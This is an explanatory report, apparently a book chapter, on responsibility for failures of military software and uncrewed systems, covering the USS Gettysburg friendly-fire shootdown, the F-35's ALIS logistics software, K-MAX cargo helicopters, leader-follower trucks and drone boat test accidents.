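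The strike group had the power to stop the shooting but didn't use it in time. At 23:25 its military lawyer noticed the blue symbols of friendly aircraft on a track that others had identified as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the group's battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. A veto within seconds might have spared the second jet its narrow escape, but there was probably too little time to save the first. A supervisor needed to know in advance where every friendly aircraft was to object that quickly.

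### Failing equipment and a crew that did not know

Gettysburg's identification equipment had been failing for weeks. Early in the deployment, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system that let the ship share tracks, identify them and coordinate weapons with other units, Business Insider reports. In the week before the shootdown, IFF Mode 5 failed an average of 11 times a day, according to the watch officer's log. Nobody told the strike group about five more failures and resets in the last five hours, although its standing orders called for fully working IFF.

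The faults were intermittent, which made them harder to notice. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators' findings that the display sometimes showed old IFF data, omitted Mode 5 replies or failed to match replies to shared tracks. While the jets were returning, a new shift unaware of the malfunction took over in the combat information center, according to The Washington Times (2025).

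Those operators could not know how weak a missing reply was as evidence of a missile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working IFF system misses the reply of one friendly aircraft in 100, and that a missile never replies. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the system misses half of all friendly replies, silence is only twice as likely from a missile. The display looks the same in both cases, so an operator who has not heard about the fault will give silence too much weight.

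Two other sources of information were impaired. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Gettysburg did not warn the helicopter's crew, and Shukla writes that the first launch disrupted their night-vision goggles as they approached the deck.

Training together might have made up for some of this, but Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A strike group official told investigators he would have liked a joint exercise longer than the two days they had, so they could try another method when one failed. The cruiser took no part in planning the strike on Yemen. Its crew had a couple of printed briefing slides, which omitted the plan for defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over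 targets. The carrier controlled the fighters and Gettysburg controlled the missile defense, so each crew needed to know what the other was doing.

The evidence about fatigue is weaker. Business Insider reported that investigators thought it might have played a role, and Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) mentions limited sleep between long shifts across the strike group. Neither source establishes how tired the people who made the decision were.

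### The captain, the discipline and the repairs

Investigators found fault throughout the chain of command. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), crew members missed warning signs, kept concerns to themselves and relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of "forceful backup," meaning subordinates did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough.

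But most of the blame fell on the captain, Justin Hodges. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said it was wrong given all the information available to him. They added that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team had been unable to help him regain awareness of the situation. They also said that action at several levels could have prevented the shot.

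It is unclear whether the Navy punished Hodges. He left the ship in January 2025, and Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved him of his post. In the Navy, "relieved" can mean dismissed or simply replaced, and The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour. The Navy was clearer about the carrier's captain, whom it relieved over a loss of confidence after a collision in February 2025. For the shootdown, a senior officer told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved," but would not say what they were. The Navy also redacted names and punishments from the report.

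Secrecy also caused trouble within the Navy. Detailed accounts by the downed jet's crew appeared on social media before the report came out. Investigators found that the aviators were upset because they saw little accountability and no action to prevent another such incident.

The Navy has said much more about its repairs. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands. The officials praised the companies that fixed the software and mentioned no penalty for the original faults.

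### How investigators divided the fault

Crowe judged Rogers by what Rogers believed when he fired, while the Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges by what he could have known. Each captain would probably have fared differently under the standard applied to the other. Rogers's own ship had recorded a climbing aircraft, and one of his officers had suggested that it was an airliner. Hodges apparently believed that missiles were approaching a carrier he had to defend. Crowe also thought that a captain in battle had to rely on his subordinates' reports because he could not check each one, and Hodges could have made the same argument.

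The condition of the equipment justifies part of the difference. Rogers had a working system and little reason to suspect that his crew was misreporting what it showed. Hodges commanded a ship with weeks of recorded failures, and investigators concluded that he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and his crew's weaknesses. They treated the defects as a reason for him to take more care, not as an excuse.

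That is fair for the problems he could have fixed. He could have insisted that each watch tell the next about IFF failures, or required a call to the carrier before anyone fired at a track near its landing path. If nobody told him about the five failures that evening, he was at fault for running a ship where such news did not reach him. But he could not rewrite the Aegis software at sea, and he had limited say over how many days his ship spent with the carrier. The Navy's software managers and more senior commanders were responsible for those matters.

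Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of that responsibility. "I failed to effectively assess the total risk," he wrote, referring to the strike group's equipment and proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support for the group. The Navy did not disclose the punishments, so the public cannot tell whether anyone who accepted the defects was disciplined.

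The case for holding the captain answerable begins with the Navy's rule of absolute command responsibility, though the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy’s Legal 'Near Miss'* notes that legal liability follows a different standard. The rule also has a practical basis, since the captain can combine reports from the radar, IFF and radio operators and hold fire when they conflict. A captain who could blame the display would have less reason to find out when it was wrong. Hodges also had a specific reason for caution that night. He had called his superiors to object when they gave the returning strike jets defensive work, so he knew that more friendly aircraft than planned might be near the ships.

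The opposing argument is that blaming the person who fires can distract from the conditions that made the mistake likely. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) made this argument days after the shootdown, drawing on Scott Snook's study of how American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Nobody outside the Navy knew the facts at the time, so this was a general warning rather than a finding. The investigation later supplied much of the evidence, including the weeks of equipment failures and the shortage of joint training. A senior official nevertheless told reporters that fleet commanders certify ships for deployment only when they have the people, training and equipment for the mission. If so, somebody either judged seven days together in 45, with failing IFF, to be good enough or never considered those facts together.

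The investigators' criticism of Hodges is compatible with this argument, because they also named failures above him. The Navy's secrecy hides those failures more than the criticism does, since the public knows that the captain left but not what happened to anyone senior to him.

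## The F-35's maintenance and supply software

Software can endanger aircrew even if it does not aim or fire weapons. The F-35 fighter relies on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to track its parts, order spares, plan repairs and flag aircraft that should not fly. ALIS raised so many false alarms that commanders regularly overruled it, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had trusted their software too much.

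### What ALIS was built to do

Lockheed Martin, the F-35's main contractor, began developing the aircraft's maintenance and supply software, ALIS, for the Pentagon in 2002. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) counts more than 65 applications in it, including some for training and mission planning. After a flight, ground crew load data from a memory device onto the squadron's server. The data then pass through a national server to a central computer that Lockheed owns.

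Some F-35 parts have an electronic logbook, which records the part's history and how many flight hours it has left. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft must be electronically "complete" before it flies, meaning ALIS has a record for every installed part that needs one. If a record is missing or wrong, ALIS signals that the jet should stay on the ground. The Pentagon gave software the job of keeping records and making the first check of whether an aircraft is fit to fly, while people kept the final decision.

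The F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for all the services, set only broad requirements for how ALIS should work. Air Force officials told GAO that the office relied on Lockheed to lead the software's development.

### One part without a record

Suppose a wheel assembly arrives at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona in the summer of 2018 without its electronic record. Lockheed's contract counts a part as ready for issue only if mechanics can install it and it has that record. A 2013 program instruction forbids mechanics to put the wheel on an aircraft, even if it looks perfect.

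The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of F-35 Ready-For-Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive Fees* (2019) describes a seven-step procedure that supply staff should follow next. They first move the wheel to a separate location in the logistics system so that nobody uses it. If they cannot find or repair the record, they send Lockheed an action request. Lockheed charges the Pentagon for resolving the request and sometimes takes months to answer.

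A jet may need a wheel before anyone has repaired the wheel's record in ALIS. In August 2017, the maintenance commander at Luke issued a local policy naming the people who could use their professional judgment to declare an aircraft safe with such parts installed. Even after one of them inspects and clears the jet, ALIS signals that it should be grounded. ALIS also cannot count the wheel's hours until the record is repaired, so mechanics track them on a spreadsheet or whiteboard and type them into ALIS after the flight.

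Mechanics at Luke told the auditors that a jet also flew on July 2, 2018, with a seat survival kit that had no proper record, and that they tracked the kit's hours on a whiteboard. The kit is a critical safety part, so an error in its hours could kill a pilot. In October 2018 the program office officially allowed aircraft to fly with parts that lacked proper records, contradicting its own 2013 instruction. Luke and Hill Air Force Base in Utah had already been doing so for months.

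The person who clears the jet can check whether the wheel is damaged and correctly fitted, and has far more time than the sergeant's fifteen seconds. But they cannot tell from an inspection how many hours a part taken from another aircraft has flown. A missing logbook is mostly a paperwork problem if the part is new, but the logbook may be the only evidence of a used part's remaining service life.

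Lockheed caused some of the errors by sending parts without records or entering wrong data. Military personnel caused others when they removed, installed or transferred parts without following the procedure.

### What the auditors counted

The DoD Inspector General collected delivery figures from three bases:

| Base | Period | Parts delivered | Parts without a proper record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
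| Hill Air Force Base, Utah | September 17–30, 2018 | 74 | 59 | 80% |
| Luke Air Force Base, Arizona | June 2018 | 263 | 213 | 81% |
| Marine Corps Air Station Beaufort, South Carolina | September 2017 | 132 | 58 | 44% |

These samples cover a month or less at each base, so they do not give a rate for the whole fleet. However, program officials told the auditors that more than half of all F-35s were flying with such parts on any given day.

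The cost is much less certain. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which checks contractors' work for the Pentagon, estimated that bad records had cost up to $303 million in military labor since 2015 and would cost up to $55 million more each year. It also estimated that each problem took $7,000 to $11,000 of labor. At those rates, the roughly 15,000 action requests that personnel submitted from December 2015 to June 2018 would account for only $105 million to $165 million, and the published audit does not explain the rest. The number of problems came from Lockheed, and the government had no independent count. The agency's firmest figure was $1.3 million, for 27 people whom three bases had taken off their normal duties to fix records.

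For its 2020 review, GAO visited five of the ten American F-35 sites and heard from more than 160 users. All five sites reported wrong, corrupt or missing records. One had between zero and 400 such problems a week over six months in 2019, and its leaders commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 bad records. Another site estimated that its people spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information by hand that ALIS should have captured. Users at every site found ALIS faster than it had been five years earlier, but Lockheed still had about 4,700 deficiencies to fix in September 2019.

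Sites that tracked the effect on flying reported that ALIS grounded jets for 0.5 to 9 percent of possible flight hours. The low figures may partly reflect how often commanders overruled its warnings. A unit that ignored every warning would have lost no flying time and looked healthier than one that obeyed them all.

Users told GAO that a squadron used to dismissing false alerts might dismiss a real one, or miss an important fact in a spreadsheet. One commander said he generally made mechanics correct the data before a flight, but in wartime he would send the aircraft and accept the risk. Neither audit linked a crash or an injury to a bad parts record.

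### How a workaround became a bonus

Lockheed could earn extra fees for keeping F-35s available to fly. Mechanics who worked around the company's failure unintentionally made its performance look better and helped it earn those fees. On July 16, 2018, 20 of the 22 jets in one unit at Luke carried parts with record problems, 172 problems in all. The unit reported all 20 as available. Under the 2013 instruction, none of the 20 should have flown, and their hours would not have counted toward Lockheed's fee.

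The DoD Inspector General also found that the program office had potentially overpaid $10.6 million in fees for 2017 and 2018. The potential overpayment came from hours that Lockheed asked to have added back for events outside its control, such as a lightning strike on one jet. The office accepted these hours without checking them against base records. Five of the nine American sites that received parts had no government representative actively overseeing the contract. The representative at Hill first told auditors he was unaware of any F-35 sustainment contract, then said he had misspoken.

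Similar adjustments continued. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) examined fees tied to the full mission capable rate, the share of time an aircraft can perform all its missions. From 2020 to 2023, adjustments to the rate moved Lockheed into a higher fee bracket in 19 of 39 performance periods. It earned more than $55 million in fees, when it would have earned an estimated $30 million on the unadjusted rates. The reasons for the adjustments appeared valid under the contract, so the fault was largely in what the program office had agreed to pay for.

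### What ODIN has achieved

By March 2020 the Pentagon had decided to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). Lieutenant General Eric Fick, then head of the F-35 program, planned to move the first squadron to ODIN in the fall of 2021 and every unit by December 2022, according to Defense Daily.

GAO found that, as of September 2024, the Pentagon had not made the changeover or set a date for it, and had made few substantive updates to the ALIS software, concentrating on hardware instead.

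DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review by the Pentagon's operational test office, covers the year to September 2025 and still describes ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance. It also mentions plans to move ALIS software onto ODIN. The software may run faster on the new hardware, but the move will not replace missing logbooks.

In February 2026 Lockheed received a $47.6 million order for logistics and mission-planning hardware, including work on the move to ODIN. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) describes ODIN as faster, smaller, more secure and less work for its users. These descriptions don't measure whether records have improved or aircraft fly more.

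GAO reports that the share of time American F-35s could perform at least one mission fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. ALIS may have contributed to the decline, but officials mainly cite scarce parts, corrosion and new jets delivered with unfinished software. GAO asked the Pentagon in 2020 to measure how much ALIS affects readiness, but as of September 2024 the Pentagon still had no method for doing so.

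### Forecasting failures

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair histories to estimate when a part will fail, so mechanics can replace it beforehand. The services have pursued it since the 2000s. In December 2022, GAO reported that they had made limited progress and did not consistently track the results.

The benefit of predictive maintenance is hard to measure even with good records. If a mechanic replaces a pump because software predicts its failure, nobody learns whether the pump would have lasted another year. A service can count the pumps it replaced early, but to know how many failures it prevented, it has to compare those aircraft with similar ones maintained without such predictions.

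Forecasts also depend on complete records of past failures. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart unstable mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. ALIS cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots have historically underreported them, according to DOT&E. A program trained on those records would overestimate the systems' reliability. DOT&E wants the aircraft to detect and record each restart automatically.

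Program officials told GAO that in some F-35 supply work, maintainers reordered parts only after the stock had run out, although they had data they could have used for simple forecasts of when to order.

### AI agents and an incomplete inventory

An AI agent is a program that can carry out a task in several steps, such as checking stock, comparing suppliers and drafting an order, without a person prompting each step. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, hired Scale AI to build planning agents for its Thunderforge project. The agents' intended uses included allocating resources across a theater of war. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also called for agents in the department's administrative work.

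GAO found that the Pentagon lacks records of how many F-35 parts it has bought and where they all are. Through fiscal 2025, the program office's counts covered only equipment worth more than $1 million. The office estimates that it needs another $7.3 billion for parts and repair material through 2031, and without accurate records it may buy parts it already owns.

An agent working from that inventory could make the same mistake much faster than a clerk. A supply officer reviewing the order would have to check outside the database to find a part missing from it. The part's record would be the same whether a truck driver or an uncrewed aircraft delivered it.

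### Who holds the evidence

Since 2012 the program has treated uninstalled F-35 parts as government property, but ownership of the data is less clear. In November 2019 the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment told Congress that many ALIS problems stemmed from sending data through Lockheed's computers, which made it unclear who owned the data. Pentagon officials also had trouble getting the source code, which they would need to lead the software's development themselves.

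This gives Lockheed considerable control over evidence about its own performance. It supplied the count of record problems and the availability hours that determined its fees. The DoD Inspector General repeatedly asked what Lockheed had charged to resolve bad records, but the company did not provide the figures. A company may have good reasons to protect its designs, but they do not justify withholding what it billed the government for correcting its own deliveries.

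GAO reports that maintainers also depend on contractor support to fix some significant corrosion because they lack the technical data. In 2014, GAO first recommended a long-term plan for acquiring such data, and the Pentagon has yet to carry it out fully.

### Who answers for a bad record

ALIS is not a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 does not apply to it. The rules for ALIS are spread across program instructions, local maintenance policies, federal purchasing regulations and contracts. The Pentagon's AI principles would also cover forecasting software or agents that use AI. None of these rules provides a single review like the one senior officials give an autonomous weapon.

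The harm can also take years to appear. Suppose a part flies 30 times while its hours are kept on a whiteboard, and someone forgets to write down two 90-minute flights. The repaired record will be three hours short for the rest of the part's life. A safety margin would probably cover that, but might not cover several hundred hours missing from a used part's history. By the time the part failed, it might have passed through several units, and the whiteboard would have been erased long before.

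An investigator would still find the name of the person who cleared the jet. That person should answer for using a part whose age nobody knew, but their approval should not excuse Lockheed for delivering the part without a record, or the program office for tolerating the practice. Commanders had a reasonable case for flying, because grounding 20 of a unit's 22 jets would have deprived pilots of training that also keeps them safe. That case is much stronger for a new wheel than for a used survival kit, and a sound policy would treat the two differently.

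The government's remedies have been weak. The Defense Contract Management Agency formally asked Lockheed to correct the record problem in November 2015, but Lockheed did not expect to finish all the corrections until 2021. On the contract for building F-35s, Lockheed accepted a charge of $7,000 for each part without a proper record. It refused the same charge on the sustainment contract, arguing that record problems under that contract cost less to fix. The sustainment contract let the Pentagon demand corrections but treated their cost as an allowable expense, so taxpayers could pay for them.

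The program office agreed in 2019 to seek compensation for parts delivered since 2015. Press reports in 2020 described a settlement of about $70 million, with the company funding work on the problem rather than paying cash. Neither audit reports discipline for anyone in the military or at Lockheed. An injured pilot who sued would also face military contractors' legal protections.

Lockheed's current sustainment contract runs through 2028 and pays incentive fees for supplying parts. None of the fees are tied directly to maintenance or to the full mission capable rate. Program officials say Lockheed has more control over supply, so it will have fewer excuses. GAO suggests that future contracts could include penalties for poor performance or drop the incentive fees.

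## Cargo helicopters and trucks without crews

Even when software orders spare parts and rations, someone has to deliver them to the unit. In Iraq and Afghanistan, that often meant sending trucks along roads where insurgents planted bombs. Planners saw resupply as an early job for autonomous vehicles because supply runs often repeat the same routes, nobody has to decide whether to fire, and a truck without a crew can hit a bomb without killing a driver. Unarmed vehicles fall outside Directive 3000.09, but they can kill people on the ground. The officer who accepts that risk may be far junior to the officials who review autonomous weapons.

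### The convoy figures

In July 2006 Richard Zilmer, a Marine general in Iraq's Anbar province, asked for alternative energy sources so that outlying bases would need fewer fuel convoys. Eady, Siegel and colleagues (2009) later estimated the number of casualties per convoy in *Sustain the Mission Project*, a study for the Army. Army records showed 3,046 soldiers and civilians killed or wounded in resupply convoys from fiscal 2003 to 2007. All but 188 of these casualties were in Iraq. The yearly number there fell from 994 in 2004 to 263 in 2007, while in Afghanistan it rose from 5 in 2003 to 75 in 2007.

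The study's main figure for Afghanistan was one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in fiscal 2007. This is a rough estimate, because the Army did not report how many convoys it ran. The researchers assumed that fuel made up half of all loads and so accounted for half of the 75 casualties. To estimate the number of fuel convoys, they divided the fuel consumed by 97,818 gallons, the capacity of a typical 16-truck convoy in Iraq. If Afghan convoys carried half as much, there would have been twice as many convoys and one casualty for every 48.

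In April 2013 Katherine Hammack, an assistant secretary of the Army, said that one in every 46 convoys in Afghanistan suffered a casualty. She also said that about 20 percent of casualties occurred during resupply, according to *Army Sees Smart Energy as Mission Critical* (2013). Her convoy rate is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because it counts convoys with at least one casualty, and a convoy may have several.

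Both sets of figures come from arguments for saving energy, but they also support the case for uncrewed vehicles. A cargo helicopter can replace a convoy, while driverless trucks reduce the number of people in it.

### The K-MAX in Afghanistan

In 2010 the Navy Department gave Lockheed Martin and Kaman a $45.8 million contract for two uncrewed cargo helicopters and three ground control stations (Lamothe, 2014, *Robotic helicopter completes Afghanistan mission, back in US*). The companies adapted the K-MAX, a commercial helicopter that loggers and firefighters used. After Navy testers reported favorably on the aircraft, Rear Admiral Bill Shannon approved it for a six-month deployment (Naval Air Systems Command, *Cargo UAS to deploy, keeping trucks off the road*). It flew its first mission on December 17, 2011, carrying about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost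 Payne (Helicopters Magazine, 2014, *U.S. Marines trail-blazing K-MAX returns home*). The Marines kept it in Afghanistan until 2014.

The K-MAX could fly itself to a planned delivery point with its cargo slung underneath. According to JustHelicopters, a combined Lockheed and Marine Corps crew supervised it using a rugged laptop and a video game controller. For weapons, this supervisory role is called being "on the loop".

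NAVAIR's *Marines find first deployed cargo unmanned aerial system ‘reliable’* reports the first detachment's results. From December 2011 to May 2012, two aircraft flew 485 sorties, all at night, and carried up to 4,500 pounds at a time. They were fully mission capable 90 percent of the time, with the rest lost about equally to weather and to maintenance or scheduling. At first, each turnaround took about 20 minutes because a pilot had to climb aboard between flights to shut the helicopter down and restart it. Turnarounds fell to six or seven minutes once the detachment had permission to attach cargo while the aircraft hovered.

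The Marines also complained that they had no remote switch to turn the helicopter off and that the controls were too simple. Designers had made the controls for an untrained Marine, but the operators were highly trained and could have managed much more of the flight. The detachment kept the simple controls because it wanted to test the concept as written.

The K-MAX flew more than 1,900 sorties over 33 months and hauled 4.5 million pounds of cargo, according to the State of Connecticut's *Robotic Helicopters Complete Mock Rescue Mission*. The number of casualties this prevented is harder to estimate. In the Army's casualty study, a 16-truck convoy carries 35,200 gallons of drinking water, or roughly 294,000 pounds. The K-MAX hauled as much weight as about 15 such convoys, which would have suffered about half a casualty in total at the study's rate of 0.034 per water convoy. But a small outpost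 would not need 16 trucks of water at once. If each convoy carried a tenth of that load and faced the same danger, the helicopters replaced about 150 convoys and prevented about five casualties. The roads of Helmand province, where the Marines were fighting, may also have been more dangerous than the 2007 average.

### The crash of June 2013

On the evening of June 5, 2013, a K-MAX carrying 2,000 pounds of rations in a net left Camp Bastion for a smaller outpost. A Marine lieutenant commanded the mission, and Lockheed contractors operated the aircraft remotely. They expected a headwind of 15 miles per hour at the landing zone, but the wind came from behind, and the helicopter began to shake. The operators tried to turn its nose into the wind. The load swung wider and wider until the helicopter crashed on the landing zone and its tail caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

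A Marine spokesman first said that the helicopter had been in autonomous mode and delivering cargo "without the input of a UAV pilot," according to KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013). The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) took this to rule out pilot error. But military investigators found that the crash was preventable and had happened because the operators intervened too late, according to a Washington Post account of their report, reprinted in UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*.

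Better information or quicker action might have prevented the crash. Personnel near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report, which could have let the operators plan an approach into the wind. When the shaking began, the operators could have turned the aircraft sooner. The people on the ground, who could see it, should have warned Camp Bastion that it was out of control. The Post does not report how many seconds any of this would have gained. The operators seem to have been slow to realize that the aircraft was in danger.

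The investigators also wrote that the helicopter could not recover by itself because of the worsening conditions and its "insufficient programming; it required human intervention." A change of wind is an ordinary hazard for a helicopter, so the designers should have expected one. They had left the recovery to people miles away whose training, judging by the investigators' recommendations, had not prepared them for a badly swinging load.

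The recommendations the Post reported cover training and better communication with ground observers, but not the software. That is a weak response to a finding that the programming was insufficient. An automatic alarm might have helped more than telling operators to watch for a swinging load. Simpler controls may also have left the operators fewer ways to intervene, though the Post does not link the detachment's earlier complaint to the crash.

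Both main faults were partly traceable to Lockheed, which had helped build the aircraft and employed its operators. Lockheed's spokesman referred questions to the military. The Marine Corps said it had changed its procedures to address every finding, and the account mentions no discipline or repayment. Descriptions of the damage to the $11.1 million helicopter differ. Lamothe says the crash destroyed it, while the State of Connecticut calls the event a "hard landing" that temporarily put it out of service.

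### Trucks that follow a leader

The Army wanted to run convoys in which most of the trucks had no crew. In 2017 it set up a project called Expedient Leader Follower, in which driverless cargo trucks followed a crewed vehicle. Oshkosh Defense supplied the trucks, Robotic Research supplied the kits that steered them, and the government contributed its own robotic software. In April 2019 the Army dedicated some of the trucks to fallen soldiers who had been truck drivers, as Halleaux (2019) reports in *U.S. Army Dedicates Autonomous Leader-Follower Trucks to Fallen 88M Soldiers*.

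An electronic link connects the lead vehicle to the trucks behind it, and sensors on the vehicles help keep the line together. The followers copy the leader and do not interpret the road themselves. According to Army Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021), they will not stop at a stop sign or turn left on their own, which is tolerable on a battlefield but dangerous in a town.

The Army's goal was for a driver, a commander and a gunner in one armored vehicle to lead nine loaded trucks. The technology at the time allowed four, according to the U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC*. If each truck would otherwise carry two soldiers, nine trucks without crews would take 18 people out of danger. The three soldiers in the lead vehicle would still be the first to reach a bomb, and they would have nobody behind them to change a tire or help fight off an attack.

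By 2021 the Army had fitted 80 trucks with the leader-follower system, 60 of them with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The Army appears to have published no failure rates from the soldiers' trials, such as how often a truck lost the leader or stopped for no reason. An official described the system as nearly ready for production, according to Defense Daily's *Army Leader-Follower Program Heading For Large Exercise; Nearing Production Readiness*. The program's managers also wanted it to be more reliable and rugged, according to Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology*.

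Without a figure for how often the trucks need help, "nearly ready" could describe very different trucks. Suppose each follower needs a soldier's help once every 100 miles. That might seem acceptable for a single truck, but nine followers on a 50-mile trip cover 450 miles, so the convoy would stop four or five times. Each time, a soldier might have to leave the armored vehicle and walk back along the road the Army was trying to keep soldiers off.

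In 2023 the Army closed the project and began converting the trucks back to ordinary ones. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) reports that the Army said it would look for commercial systems instead of developing its own. Robotic Research said it had received $53.1 million for the last 60 months of work. The Army did not publicly blame the trucks' performance. Either the great progress private companies had made with driverless vehicles or a kit that stopped too often could explain the decision on its own.

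### Kits without a leader, and smaller aircraft

The Army's replacement is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System. In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, acting for the Army, asked companies for kits that could convert existing military trucks. The kits had to work in military environments, and their intended missions included convoys, remote driving and waypoint navigation, in which a truck drives itself between points on a map. A selected company would need to be able to convert up to six vehicles within a year and 50 or more within 30 months.

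Waypoint navigation leaves more decisions to the truck than following a leader does, especially off the road. A follower can use the leader's path as evidence that the ground will hold a truck, but a truck driving alone across a field has to tell tall grass from a ditch. If it gets this wrong, there may be nobody nearby to pull it out.

In 2025 the Army and the Defense Innovation Unit kept two companies in the competition, Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, and planned to choose one by fiscal 2026, according to OEM Off-Highway's *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*. Forterra, formerly called Robotic Research, was also part of the closed project that the new one succeeds.

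The Office of Naval Research developed a package of sensors and software that could let different helicopters fly without a crew. It demonstrated the package on a K-MAX in 2014, according to Seapower's *Marine Corps Sees Cargo UAVs as the Future of Logistics*. The Marine Corps has since bought a much smaller electric drone, the TRV-150, which carries up to about 150 pounds over a few miles. The TRV-150 would need 14 flights to move the rations aboard the K-MAX that crashed. A falling TRV-150 would do less damage than a falling helicopter, but the additional flights would create more chances for one to fall on someone.

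### A following truck hits a car

Suppose a crewed vehicle leads four driverless trucks out of a training range in Louisiana. They drive at 30 miles per hour, 165 feet apart. The convoy commander, in the lead vehicle, sees that a public road is clear and crosses it. The fourth truck reaches the road 15 seconds later and follows the same path. By then a car has arrived, and the truck hits it and kills the driver. A soldier is in the truck's cab as safety operator, with a brake pedal and orders to use it if anything goes wrong.

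The Army requires units to identify such hazards beforehand, add precautions, and have someone with the authority to do so accept the risk that remains. According to the U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021), commanders must tell subordinates how much risk they will tolerate, and subordinates must pass what they know about hazards up to the person deciding. The level of risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how probable it is. Each command decides who may accept which level. The table applies the levels in U.S. Army Garrison Fort Jackson's *Commander Risk Management and Risk Acceptance Authority* to a crash that would kill someone:

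| Probability of a fatal crash | Level of risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Moderate | A garrison director |
| Seldom or occasional | High | The garrison commander |
| Likely or frequent | Extremely high | The commanding general |

A transportation company would follow its own command's list, but the rank required would probably rise with the risk in a similar way. A planner who writes "unlikely" instead of "seldom" would therefore send the decision to a more junior person. To choose honestly between those words, the planner needs failure rates from the truck's trials. A unit without those rates has to guess, and it has a reason to guess low because a senior commander may refuse or take longer to answer.

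The convoy commander had to follow the plan, including its precautions. If the plan called for soldiers to stop traffic at the crossing and she skipped this to save time, much of the fault is hers. If the plan kept the convoy on closed range roads, she took a risk that nobody had accepted. But if the approved plan relied on her looking both ways, the plan was bad, because the fourth truck arrived 15 seconds after she looked. With nine followers, the last would have arrived 34 seconds after her look.

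The safety operator had to watch the road and brake. At 30 miles per hour, a truck covers 44 feet each second. If he takes a second and a half to react and the truck needs another 60 feet to stop, it travels 126 feet after he first sees a car. If the car pulled out 100 feet ahead, he could not have stopped in time, however alert he was. If it was in view from 300 feet away and he was asleep, he failed in his duty. An investigator would need the truck's recorded speed, position and braking to tell which happened.

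Whoever accepted the risk for the unit needed the authority to do so and had to ask what the trucks could not do. Under one U.S. Army garrison policy, a director who signed for a high risk would have exceeded his authority, and directors may not delegate medium-risk decisions any further. An officer who had the authority, read the test results and ordered sensible precautions may have done nothing wrong, even though someone died. He still owes an explanation, because the driver of the car never agreed to the risk. Any claim for compensation would follow separate rules.

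The developer had to test the truck at crossings, tell the Army clearly that the followers copied the leader, and fix the faults it had agreed to fix. If the developer gave that warning and the unit crossed public roads anyway, the unit bears most of the responsibility. If the developer knew that the sensors often missed cars coming from the side and didn't tell the Army, the unit's risk assessment was wrong through no fault of the person who signed it. But in the leader-follower project, the Army was one of the developers. If government software had failed to detect the car, the Army would have had to investigate its engineers as well as its drivers.

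## Uncrewed boats and wingman aircraft

The Army's leader-follower trucks copied the movements of a crewed vehicle, so the convoy commander had few orders to give them. The Navy and the Air Force want one person to direct several machines that choose their own course. The Navy is testing small drone boats that can move in a group. The Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly as wingmen to crewed fighters. Both programs have had accidents in testing, and most of the known causes were in ordinary control software, not in any decision to fire.

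### The boat accidents of 2025

In July 2025 the Navy tested drone boats from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, off the coast of California. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported the collision on August 20. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a gray boat adrift and a black one approaching at high speed. Neither account makes clear which company's boat had stalled.

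A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical attention. On a crewed boat under tow, someone aboard can shut down the engine, but this captain had to rely on software or a distant operator to do that.

The Navy appears not to have published an investigation of either accident. The Navy and both companies declined to comment to Reuters. The only public explanation comes from one anonymous person whom Reuters describes as having direct knowledge. That person blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Reuters does not report who made the errors, so it is unclear whether an operator sent a wrong command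 or the software mishandled a correct one.

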